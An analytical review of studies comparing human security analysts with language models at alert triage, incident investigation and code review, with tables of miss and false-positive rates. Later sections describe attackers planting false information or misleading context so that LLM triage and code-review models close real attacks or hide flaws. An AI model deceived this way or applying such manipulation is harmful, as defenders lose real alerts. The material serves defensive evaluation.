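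Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners from security operations centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The 99% false-positive rate in their title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement. A survey respondent reported one real threat in every 100 alerts, while another reported 50 in every 200.

Many of these alerts come from software that is working properly. Interviewees distinguished errors from "benign triggers", where a rule matches what its author meant it to match but the activity has an innocent explanation. For example, a rule may correctly identify an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep. Other rules are crude. One customer sold a piece of furniture under the name "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alert.

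An analyst has to know the organisation to recognise an innocent explanation. One interviewee's team spent a long time investigating a large amount of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and the networking team at the next desks did not know about it either. This kind of context is relevant in Thompson's terms. Withholding it from analysts, as a forensic laboratory would withhold a confession from an examiner, would make triage worse.

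The threshold for forwarding an alert also depends on who employs the analyst. Some centres monitor other companies' networks for a fee, and interviewees said analysts there forward many alerts to be safe, partly because they fear looking incompetent.

### Twelve analysts and six alerts from their own network

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC on alerts that their own software had raised some weeks earlier. The analysts had their usual tools and access rights, and 30 minutes for six cases. They could not talk to each other or use AI, and did not know how many cases were real attacks. For each case, they had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and explain why in their own words.

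| Case | Published status | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan by the company's own vulnerability scanner | Harmless | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' connections that a firewall rule allowed | Harmless | 11 | 1 |
| Attempt to contact an attacker's control server, blocked | Attack | 9 | 5 |
| 31,518 events from Windows connection checks | Harmless | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated internal traffic caused by unstable Wi-Fi | Harmless | 9 | 3 |
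| Malicious script, quarantined | Attack | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made 60 correct decisions out of 72 (83%). Moosmann and colleagues report that the analysts also correctly explained 22 of the 60 (although the counts for the separate cases add up to 23). For instance, most analysts recognised the developers' traffic as harmless, but only one mentioned that it was an authorised test.

The explanation score is less reliable than the decision score because it depends on the judgment of three reviewers, who initially agreed on 82% of the explanations. Two of them accepted only one explanation of the developers' traffic, "developer test", which the third rejected as too vague. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that analysts often decide by intuition, but they concede that some may have known the reason but written it down badly. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly everything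 they asked for was in the logs or the company's equipment database.

The 83% also doesn't separate errors on attacks from errors on harmless alerts. Two of the six cases were attacks, so the 12 analysts had 24 decisions to make about attacks and 48 about harmless alerts. On the attacks, they gave four wrong answers and left one blank, a failure rate of 21% (5 of 24). On the harmless alerts, they gave five wrong answers and left two blank, a failure rate of 15% (7 of 48).

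A simple 95% interval for the miss rate of 5 in 24 runs from about 9% to 40%. It treats the 24 decisions as independent, although each analyst made two of them. Five different analysts made the five misses, so one weak participant does not explain the rate. Four analysts made all seven errors on harmless alerts. A more serious limitation is that the study used only two attacks. Adding analysts would narrow the interval, but it would still describe only these two attacks, which might be unusually easy or hard to detect.

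Security software had stopped both attacks before anyone looked at them. An analyst might close such an alert because the danger has passed, and one of the weakest participants justified a decision by saying the action had been prevented. Some of the five errors may therefore reflect a disagreement about what counts as a true alarm.

### The disputed fourth case

The published classification of the fourth case is doubtful. Moosmann and colleagues list the Windows connection checks as a trivial false alarm in their table of cases, but call the alert a true alarm in a footnote, explaining that this kind of traffic is legitimate but that this machine should never have produced it. Nine analysts answered "false alarm" and three answered "true alarm".

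| Treatment of the fourth case | All decisions correct | Errors on real alarms | Errors on harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, as in the table | 60 of 72 (83%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Left out | 51 of 60 (85%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| Real, as in the footnote | 54 of 72 (75%) | 14 of 36 (39%) | 4 of 36 (11%) |

Leaving the case out is the safest choice, since it hardly changes the results. If the footnote is right, however, the analysts missed real alarms nearly twice as often as published. The correct answers come from the company's own records, which are less reliable than ground truth created by an experimenter. A machine doing something it should not could be misconfigured rather than under attack.

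More than 70% of the participants had worked in IT for at least ten years, but none had been a SOC analyst for more than three years, and four had been one for less than six months. In normal work, 92% of them consult colleagues when they are unsure, which they could not do in the experiment, so their error rate as a team may well be lower.

Moosmann and colleagues compare their results with a 2024 exercise in which four practitioners each judged ten alerts. They got 36 of the 40 right, and three of the four errors were on alerts that deserved attention. The experimenters attributed all but one of the errors to differences between the exercise and the analysts' normal working conditions.

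### Junior analysts with and without a checklist

Kersten and colleagues had better ground truth in their 2023 experiment because they planted the attacks themselves. They took 178 real alerts from the network of a customer of a Dutch security operations centre (SOC) and added 22 more by replaying recorded malware traffic through the SOC's sensors. Ten junior analysts, all interns from a university security programme, each judged 80 of the 200 alerts in four sittings.

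Five of the analysts followed a structured process that covered the relevance of the rule, any related alerts, the circumstances of the affected computer and the evidence of an attack, but left the conclusion to them. The other five worked as they liked. A senior analyst, working blind, labelled 50 of the alerts, including all 22 from the attacks, and Kersten and colleagues calculated accuracy on those 50.

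| Group | Attack alerts missed | 95% interval | Labelled harmless alerts escalated | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set process | 15 of 44 (34%) | 22–49% | 3 of 56 (5%) | 2–15% |
| Structured process | 5 of 44 (11%) | 5–24% | 3 of 56 (5%) | 2–15% |

The intervals again don't account for the same people making many of the decisions. Analysts were right 82% of the time without the process and 92% with it. According to the abstract, the second group was 2.5 times more likely to be accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which overstates the difference when most answers are right.

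On these figures, the process prevented two thirds of the misses and caused no extra false positives. But the 56 labelled decisions are only a small part of the harmless alerts that each group saw. The published totals also include unlabelled alerts from the ordinary network, which the same research group later classified as harmless. Across all the harmless alerts, the analysts who followed the process escalated 28 of 356 (7.9%), compared with 18 of 356 (5.1%) for the others.

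The process therefore seems to have improved the analysts' judgment and also lowered their threshold for escalating alerts a little. On the fuller counts, d′, which measures how well the analysts told real attacks from harmless alerts, rose from about 2.0 to 2.6, so most of the benefit came from better judgment. One analyst using the process escalated a harmless scan because one step had turned up too little evidence and the analyst wanted a senior colleague to check.

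The first five interns to arrive got the process and the next five did not. Because they were not assigned at random, a difference between the two intakes could explain part of the result. Three of the five interns without the process made 12 of their group's 15 misses, and one of them missed five of eight attack alerts, so replacing one or two people could have changed the miss rate considerably. All the attacks involved malware, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of attack, such as those using stolen passwords.

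Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, studied how five interns at the same SOC made decisions by having them think aloud during 400 investigations. The interns checked the circumstances of the affected computer in 97% of investigations, but looked at direct evidence about the attack in 58% and at related alerts in only 48%. They took a median of four steps for a harmless alert and eight for an attack. When four other interns used a tool that displayed a structured investigation process on screen, they considered related alerts in 89% of 36 investigations.

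Kersten and colleagues do not report in these results whether the interns' verdicts were right. The 200 alerts have exactly the same mix of types as in the 2023 publication, and the five analysts received them in the same arrangement. The two publications therefore probably describe overlapping data and should not count as independent evidence.

### False alarms at 50% and at 86%

A common claim is that floods of false alarms make analysts worse at their jobs. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested this by varying the share of false alarms at random. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing mailing lists, the IT security office and two security courses, and excluded one who failed an attention check. Few of the volunteers were probably working analysts.

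Each volunteer judged 50 simulated alerts about "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. A guide explained how to spot innocent causes, such as software that disguises a user's location. One group saw 25 real alerts and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 real alerts and 43 false alarms. Neither group learned the proportion of real alerts or whether their answers were right.

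| Result | 50% false alarms (25 people) | 86% false alarms (26 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Real alerts escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Precision, median | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in detection was not (p = 0.098). Layman and Roden conclude that software with fewer false alarms would make analysts more accurate.

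The fall in precision does not support that conclusion, because precision depends on the share of alerts that are real as well as on the analyst. The averages in the table imply that the first group escalated about 28% of false alarms and the second group about 23%. Someone who escalates 78% of real alerts and 28% of false alarms has a precision of 74% when 25 of 50 alerts are real, and of 31% when 7 are. The lower share of real alerts therefore explains nearly all of the drop in the experiment. The extra false alarms wasted more effort, but there is no sign that they made people worse at recognising a false alarm.

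The detection result is inconclusive. With groups of this size and the reported spread, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 17 percentage points, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. The medians add little information, because with only seven real alerts a single miss lowers a person's score by 14 points.

The most robust effect is that the second group took longer, about 21 seconds per alert compared with about 16 for the first. Layman and Roden suggest that people who see few real alerts take longer to learn what one looks like. The result may not apply to alerts that require a search through logs, because participants made very quick decisions about six items of information. Moosmann and colleagues, by comparison, allowed about five minutes per case.

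In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reported on a larger study of 148 analysts who investigated alerts with or without an AI tool. Dropzone AI, which sells such a tool, commissioned the study. The unaided analysts' results could serve as a human baseline, but they need independent confirmation first, because worse results made the sponsor's product look better.

### Fatigue, rare attacks and bias

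When an analyst dismisses an alert about a real attack, the records don't show whether she was tired, had seen too few attacks or had made up her mind too early. These causes need different remedies, and existing experiments only partly separate them.

Fatigue should make an analyst worse late in a shift than early in it, whatever the alerts contain. Alahmadi and colleagues describe checking alerts as tedious work that can lead to burnout and desensitise people, but their interviews cannot measure how many attacks tired analysts miss. They also cite an earlier study in which SOC staff did not consider false alarms a major problem. In Layman and Roden's experiment, participants decided faster as they went on, which could reflect either learning or fatigue. The two groups rated their workload about the same. But the task took only 13 to 19 minutes, so it is weak evidence about an eight-hour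 shift. A proper test would show the same alerts to analysts at different times of day.

Even an analyst who isn't tired can miss attacks when they are rare, because someone who hardly ever sees an attack stops expecting one. Layman and Roden cite a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious e-mails only when 99% of the e-mails were harmless. Neither of Layman and Roden's groups faced such a high proportion of harmless cases, which may be why their detection result was unclear.

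In an experiment by Dutt and others, participants trained on alerts of which either 52% or 12% were threats, then judged a new set in which 32% were threats. Those who had seen more threats in training caught more of them and raised fewer false positives. Greater willingness to raise the alarm would have increased false positives, so the rarity of threats in training had limited what people learned as well as how willing they were to raise the alarm. Practice on known attacks would address this, and a SOC can provide it without changing its software.

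The rarity of real attacks also affects how much people trust alerts. In several experiments on warning systems, people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on it about that often. This is a poor strategy if they can't tell real alarms from false ones, because someone who responds to a random quarter of the alarms will catch only about a quarter of the real ones.

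Confirmation bias would show up in how an analyst handles a particular alert, and the best example is one from the 2023 experiment that pointed to possible banking malware. The alert relied on a technique for fingerprinting encrypted connections that had produced many false alarms at that SOC. Kersten and colleagues report that two analysts who had seen those false alarms and were not using the structured process wrongly closed the alert. Analysts often muttered that alerts of this type would probably be false. Those who followed the process found a related alert involving the same address and escalated it, and one of them remarked that it was strange because such alerts were never interesting.

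The analysts reasonably expected a false alarm, because this type of alert had nearly always been one. Suppose that 1% of such alerts are real, and that a second alert from the same address is 50 times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm. Finding the second alert raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 34%, which is easily enough to escalate. The analysts' mistake was to stop before making a quick check that could have changed their minds. This resembles the CIA's refusal to obtain the Italian rocket specifications, though a hurried analyst might skip the check without being attached to her first guess.

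Another analyst dismissed a connection to an attacker's server because it contained only 10 packets of data, below a minimum of 50. The SOC had no such minimum for this type of alert. The number came from a rule of thumb for a different attack, in which someone tries many passwords in a row. The mistake came from a gap in knowledge rather than from fatigue or bias.

### Testing bias and planted evidence on defenders

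None of these experiments varied what analysts believed before they saw an alert, so confirmation bias remains only a plausible explanation for a few anecdotes. Moosmann and colleagues gave everyone the same cases, Kersten and colleagues varied the working method, and Layman and Roden varied the proportion of false alarms. A direct test would randomly assign analysts to two groups, show both the same alerts, and tell one group, for example, that a colleague had closed a similar alert as harmless an hour earlier. As in the forensic experiments, the remark would have to be uninformative, because otherwise analysts would be right to use it.

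These studies also included no evidence planted to mislead the analysts. The attacks that Kersten and colleagues replayed left only the ordinary traces of malware. An intruder could mislead analysts by making an attack appear to come from a trusted source, because analysts close many alerts when they recognise one.

All 12 analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study correctly closed the port scan, and eight explained that it came from the company's own vulnerability scanner. If an intruder had taken control of that scanner, the first alerts might have looked identical. Testing whether analysts would notice the difference would require pairs of cases, one with a trusted machine working normally and one with the same machine compromised, and some trace elsewhere in the logs that distinguishes them. An experimenter could then count how many analysts look for that trace, and determine whether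 those who miss the compromise never searched for the trace or found it and explained it away.

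## Language models doing the same investigative work

A language model that can search an organisation's logs can triage alerts by following the same steps as a junior analyst. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues measured how often a model misses attacks when it works this way.

ALERT-BENCH contains 1,247 security alerts, of which 225 came from an attack and 1,022 were harmless. Ordinary monitoring software raised the alerts during a replay of four days of logs from a network under attack. The recording came with notes on which events belonged to the attack, and these served as ground truth. The model received one alert at a time and had to decide what to search for and when to stop.

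### Five common designs and one new one

Tsegai and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, in the version OpenAI released in April 2025, in five widely used designs, each of which sets when the model searches, answers and reviews its answer. They then built a sixth design, AIDA, to correct the failures they had found. The model judged every alert once under each design. Some counts in the table are calculated from published rates.

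| Design | Procedure | Misses (of 225) | False positives (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after seeing the last result | 116 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Three ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then a review of its own verdict | 115 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then checking questions about the verdict | 158 | 69 |
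| AIDA | An investigator, a challenger and a judge | 7 | 12 |

The five common designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, and the simplest did best. The most elaborate, Chain-of-Verification, generated more than six times as much text per alert and missed the most.

The designs often missed different attacks. Only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five, and only 32 were caught by all five. Escalating an alert whenever any design did so would have cut the miss rate to 12%, but would also have sent 143 harmless alerts to analysts.

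### Empty searches as grounds for closing

Attacks were often missed when searches found no records. In the ReAct design, GPT-4.1 closed 69 of the 70 attack alerts for which no search had found a record, compared with 47 of the other 155. Across the five designs, 211 of the 602 misses followed investigations that found no records.

As with the searches for Iraq's laboratories, an empty result is only as informative as the search was thorough, and here it was almost uninformative. When the designs closed an alert after finding no records, they were right 937 times out of 1,148, or 82%. Harmless alerts made up 82% of the whole set, so an alert with empty searches was no more likely to be harmless than the average alert.

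One miss, by AIDA on a second recording, shows how this can happen. An attacker's scanner had requested a long list of addresses from a web server to see which existed. The model searched the logs for one of those addresses, which appeared only once, so it found only the alert it had started from. Searching for the computer that sent the requests would probably have exposed the rest of the scan.

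Empty searches correlate with misses but may not cause them, since something else, such as a misreading of the alert, could lead to both a badly aimed search and a wrong verdict. An experimenter could test for this by hiding the records in half of the investigations. But none of the five designs included a check on whether the model had searched enough before closing an alert, and in four of them the model had found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one.

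### Reviews that broke correct verdicts

GPT-4.1 became less accurate when it reviewed its own verdicts. In the Self-Refine design, the review changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. In Chain-of-Verification, it changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong.

The review was slightly better than chance at finding errors. About 91% of the verdicts were correct before the review, so reversing 95 of them at random would have corrected only about nine. One in six of the review's reversals was correct, but more than half needed to be correct to improve overall accuracy.

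The two reviews also caused different errors. Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations and raised false positives from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification reduced the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model had found no new record, so it was usually reinterpreting the evidence it already had.

### What the challenger and the judge added

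AIDA divides the work between separate instances of the model. An investigator searches the logs and commits to a written verdict that cites the evidence. A challenger then receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge decides the case or sends it back for more searching. Closing an alert requires either evidence of a harmless cause or a reasonably complete investigation.

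This design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. The challenger and the judge did not lower that rate, because they caught none of the attacks that the investigator missed. The judge overturned the investigator 31 times, correctly every time, but all 31 were harmless alerts that the investigator had wanted to escalate.

Tsegai and colleagues also tested the investigator by itself on 300 of the alerts, including 54 from the attack. It missed four, the same number as the full design, but made five false positives compared with the full design's one.

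The fall in misses must therefore come mostly from changes to the investigator. Tsegai and colleagues warned it that an empty search does not show an alert to be harmless, told it to try other search terms, and said that missing an attack is much worse than escalating a harmless alert. They adjusted these instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, so the instructions may suit this attack unusually well.

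The warning about costs would be expected to lower the model's decision threshold, and false positives did rise from 1 with Direct-Prompt to 12 with AIDA. A lower threshold does not explain the whole improvement, however. On the equal-spread model of signal detection, d′ rose from about 3.3 to 4.1. If Direct-Prompt had merely lowered its threshold until it made 12 false positives, it would still have missed about 14% of the attacks. (This estimate is rough because it rests on Direct-Prompt's single false positive.)

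### Two detection rules and 220 alerts

The attack in this recording was mostly a scan of a website, so 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules, both triggered by a web server rejecting requests. Neither rule raised any harmless alerts. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing everything else would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and produced no false positives, which is better than any of the six designs did.

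Nobody could have known this in advance, so it is not a fair comparison. But it means a model could score very well on ALERT-BENCH by recognising one type of alert, without investigating anything. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that were not part of the website scan. Three of its seven misses may have been unavoidable, because their log lines differed from those of harmless activity only in the time and a process number.

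The results on the second recording are somewhat reassuring, because it contained a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft. About 20 of its 337 alerts were attack alerts, and AIDA missed one of them. Neither recording contained planted evidence, so the results cannot show how well any of the designs would work on a forged trace.

The miss rates of the common designs also apply only to GPT-4.1, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Tsegai and colleagues tried AIDA with five freely downloadable models on the 300 alerts, and the results varied widely. Of the 54 attack alerts, Qwen3.5 9B missed 4, the much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed 21, and Llama 3.1 8B missed 49. Gemma 4 31B missed none but made 31 false positives.

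### Whole incidents

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026) tested models on the step after an alert is triaged, working out how an attack happened. The test, SIABench, has 229 questions about 25 incidents taken from websites that train security analysts. A model might have to find a hidden program in a copy of a computer's memory, or identify which machine in a record of network traffic was probing the others.

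| Model | Incidents with every answer right (of 25) | Average share of questions right | Wrong answers | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 82% | 11% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 81% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 71% | 24% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 58% | 19% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 1 | 41% | 58% | 1% |

These are five of the 11 models. The best of them solved eight of 25 incidents, but this is a strict measure, because an incident had nine questions on average and one mistake meant it did not count as solved. One mistake could also lead to others, since a model that failed to extract a malicious file could not answer the later questions about it.

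The last two columns show a problem similar to that of "inconclusive" answers from forensic examiners. GPT-4o failed on far more questions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also gave up on far more. Both were wrong on about a quarter of the questions they answered. GPT-4o may have given up on the hardest questions, which would make its error rate misleadingly low. o3-mini almost never gave up and was wrong on most questions.

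The weaker models often investigated superficially. When asked which machine was probing the network, they named the one that had sent the most traffic, while stronger models looked for the one that had contacted many different ports.

Solutions to the training exercises are published, so models might have memorised them. Jajodia and colleagues reworded the exercises and removed names, and also tried exercises published after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly on four of these newer exercises. This is encouraging, but the test was small and most of the questions were easy.

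SIABench's 25 incidents were all real attacks, so they cannot be used to measure false positives. A separate set of 135 alerts mixed real attacks with harmless traffic, and Jajodia and colleagues describe the four models' results on it as strong. But each alert came with the relevant traffic attached, so the models did not have to decide where to look. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

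### Triage when the attacker interferes

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026), Canale studied triage inside a complete detection system. He simulated a 200-person technology company, along with 26 types of attack and plenty of innocent activity that resembled them. Conventional software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model then decided which alerts analysts would see. He used two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the much newer Gemini 4, which he ran at a low reasoning setting.

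Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also closed many alerts about real attacks. Of the 39 attacks the software had detected, 17 (44%) had no alert left after flash-lite's triage, and 12 (31%) had none left after Gemini 4's. Counting lost attacks is stricter than counting missed alerts, since an attack usually raises several alerts and analysts need to see only one. Neither model cited an event that was absent from the material it received, so invented evidence did not cause the losses.

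Canale then added an attacker who could supply false information and learn from each verdict. Flash-lite had already closed 19 of 46 attacks without interference. Of the remaining 27, it closed 22% at the attacker's first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 without interference and 17% of the others at the first attempt, then no more in three further attempts. The numbers are small, but Gemini 4 was clearly harder to mislead. The attacker's false information worked as planted evidence. Canale also tested giving the model orders, which had almost no effect.

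A fixed limit on which alerts the model could close gave more protection than a better model did. In Canale's recommended system, the software sends the most suspicious alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close the others only when it states high confidence. Over three simulated periods, the software found 127 attacks, only 25 of which depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Over three new periods, it missed four attacks.

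The attacker tried to hide seven attacks in this system and failed every time. Seven straight failures would happen about one time in five even if the attacker's true success rate were 20%, so this is weak evidence that the system is safe. The simulation also contained about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of that size would face, and Canale warns that at realistic rates false positives would take up much more of the analysts' time.

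### A reward that set the threshold

Canale also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do triage, and the results show how a decision threshold can get into a model by accident. He first trained it on correct answers. He then used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives points for its answers and adjusts to earn more. The main points were:

| | Harmless alert | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close | +1 | −1 |
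| Send to an analyst | 0 | +0.5 |

Suppose the model puts the probability of an attack at p. Closing the alert earns (1 − p) − p points on average, and sending it on earns 0.5p. Closing therefore pays better whenever

1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4.

The scoring rewards a model for closing an alert that has a 39% chance of being an attack, a threshold few security teams would choose.

Canale tested the model on types of attack missing from its training. It wrongly closed 36% of the attack alerts before reinforcement learning, and between 43% and 86% across six runs afterwards. He considers the reward a plausible cause of the increase but could not confirm it. A fivefold penalty for closing an attack alert gave mixed results, partly because of how the training method rescales rewards.

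### Wason's task for language models

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues tested whether a model given a belief looks for evidence against it, which none of these triage experiments did. Their paper, *Failing to Falsify* (April 2026), used a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and let them propose other triples to find out what it was. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed triples such as 8, 10, 12, which fitted. The actual rule was that the numbers increased. A triple such as 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the guess but still fits the rule.

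The models played 80 games with different rules. In each game, they alternated between guessing the rule and testing a triple, for up to 45 turns. Jhaveri and colleagues counted how many of the tested triples fit the model's guess and how many did not. The table shows the share that did not fit, calculated from their ratios. "With reasoning" means that the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

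| Model | Rules found | Tests that broke the model's own guess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 6% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 41% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 11% | 20% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 50% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 73% | 40% |

Every model mostly proposed triples that fit its guess about the rule. Models that more often tried triples that did not fit their guess found more rules. But with reasoning, the Qwen models found more rules even though they tried such triples much less often. So one-sided testing can explain only part of the difference between models.

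Testing a triple that fits the guess is not always a sign of bias. If the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, only such a triple can show that the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that their hidden rules were generally broad, as Wason's was. The measure is therefore reasonable for this game, but would be misleading in an investigation where the first suspicion is too broad.

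Two prompts that psychologists had designed for people helped, mainly in configurations with reasoning. One told the model to choose a property of its last triple and try the opposite. The other asked it to look for the hidden rule and its complement at the same time. Jhaveri and colleagues report that average success rose from 42% to 56%, but these figures match only the six configurations with reasoning. In the five without reasoning, the first prompt raised success from 19% to 25% and the second lowered it to 13%.

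All the models in this experiment now have stronger successors, and Canale's two Gemini models are both newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The game is also very different from casework. Its feedback is always true, and it allows 45 free tests, whereas an investigator may have only one chance to search a log before someone deletes it.

### Author labels, wording and earlier verdicts

Contextual bias is easier to test in models than in people, because an experimenter can show a model the same evidence many times without it remembering. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether pieces of program code contained a security flaw, changing only the text around the code. One version described the code's author as either a leading security engineer or a new junior developer. Another stressed either the benefit of passing safe code or the harm from missing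 a flaw. A third gave the result of an earlier automated check, "safe" or "vulnerable".

The main test used 435 flawed functions and a corrected version of each. Each cell in the table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of functions the model flagged when the text was alarming instead of reassuring. The first figure is for flawed functions and the second is for corrected ones.

| Cue | GPT 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mistral Small 3 |
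|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior author instead of expert | −4 / −6 | −1 / −2 | +4 / +3 | +24 / +25 |
| Harm of a miss instead of benefit of passing safe code | +21 / +22 | +14 / +19 | +20 / +21 | +30 / +27 |
| Earlier verdict "vulnerable" instead of "safe" | −9 / −11 | +28 / +32 | +4 / +5 | −9 / −14 |

The two figures in each cell are close. The cues made a model more or less likely to flag code of either kind, so they shifted its threshold but left its discrimination roughly unchanged. When a cue changed a verdict to "vulnerable", the model often could not point to the real flaw.

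The models had little discrimination to lose, however. Half of the functions were flawed, and in the experiment with author labels, only 49% to 55% of the functions that models flagged were flawed, compared with the 50% expected from flagging at random. A model that can barely tell flawed code from corrected code has little to go on except the label, much as a novice judging a fingerprint has little to go on except the story. Experiments on a task the models do well might find smaller shifts, or a loss of discrimination that could not show up here.

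Whether the shifts are errors depends on the cue. The author's reputation does not change what the code does, so a model should ignore it. A statement about the harm from missing a flaw can justify moving a threshold, because the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Tsegai and colleagues put such a statement into AIDA's instructions on purpose. An earlier verdict is relevant if the tool that produced it is reasonably accurate, but a model that adopts the verdict adds no independent evidence.

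Some of the reported effects may also be ordinary inconsistency. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on 27 flawed functions when the author label changed, 12 in the expected direction and 15 in the other. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposite biases that cancel out, but random variation between runs would produce the same pattern.

In a simulated code-review system, an attacker who exploited these effects hid up to 97% of the flaws that the model had previously found. Telling the model to ignore everything except the code did not prevent this.

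### False reports from a tool

The cues in that experiment were general, such as a name or a one-word verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) instead gave models notes from a program that analyses code, with specific claims that the models could check against the code itself. Some notes were true, some reported a missing safety check as present, and some reported an existing check as missing. The experiment covered 916 pairs of flawed and corrected functions and eleven model configurations from four companies, including DeepSeek's deepseek-chat.

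False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy. Liu and Gao argue that a warning led the model to look for the check and find it, while the model tended to accept an assurance without looking. In their answers, models disputed false warnings far more often than false assurances.

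Liu and Gao argue that this differs from the pure threshold shift that Shahriar and colleagues found, because a change in willingness to flag code should move verdicts by similar amounts in both directions. They fixed the hypothesis in advance and repeated the comparison on seven new models. False assurances again moved verdicts more, by 0.16 on average (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24). The argument is fairly strong, though they concede that the size of the gap depends partly on how readily each model already flags code.

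In practice, false assurances of this kind make it harder for a model to tell flawed functions from corrected ones. They are closer to planted evidence than to irrelevant context. The model could have checked the claim but often did not, as when GPT-4.1 closed an alert after one poorly targeted search.

Telling models to be sceptical did not reliably help, and the best such instruction failed when Liu and Gao tested it on new functions. Checking each claim in a separate request and then showing the model which claims had failed raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant. True notes improved accuracy by only about two points, so a tool that is sometimes wrong could easily do more harm than good.

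### Newer models and persistent errors

Several of these experiments include an older and a newer model from the same company, which gives some idea of how results change as models get stronger. In SIABench, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave up on 26% of questions and GPT-5 on 0.4%, but the share answered wrong fell only from 19% to 15%. Between Anthropic's older and newer models, the share answered wrong fell from 24% to 11%.

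More capable models can still be biased. Shahriar and colleagues found that author labels hardly affected GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the newer models they tested, but wording about the harm of missing a vulnerability still shifted both by about 14 points or more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reacted more strongly than Mistral Small 3 to an earlier "safe" or "vulnerable" verdict, despite being far more capable.

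Companies have released stronger models since almost all of these tests, and GPT-4.1 was 18 months old when Tsegai and colleagues published. Only Canale used a model from the newest generation, Gemini 4, and it still left 31% of the detected attacks without an alert when no fixed rule limited what it could close.

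## Comparing human and model failure rates

Gemini 4 lost 31% of the attacks in Canale's simulation. To judge whether that is a poor result, we need to know how many of them human analysts would have lost. The table lists the main results for people and models, which come from different tasks and often measure different things.

| Task | Who took part | Misleading input | Truth known? | Rate found |
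|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint pairs | 169 examiners | None | Yes | 0.15% false positives, 7.5% misses |
| Fingerprint pairs judged years earlier | 6 experts | Alibi or confession | Only by expert agreement | 17% of judgments changed with a story, 8% without |
| Drug screen near the cut-off | 58 students | Story about the death | Yes | 30% wrong with the story, 9% without |
| Hard drive with 11 traces | 53 examiners | Story about the suspect | Yes | 35–62% of traces missed |
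| Forged and genuine drives | 13 students | Planted evidence | Yes | No forgeries missed, one genuine drive called forged |
| Iraq's weapons in 2002 | US intelligence agencies | Fabricated reports | Only afterwards | One estimate, so no rate |
| A captive's tribe | 50 British analysts | None | Yes | Probabilities off by 21–26 points |
| Alerts from the analysts' own network | 12 analysts | None | From company records | 21% misses, 15% false positives |
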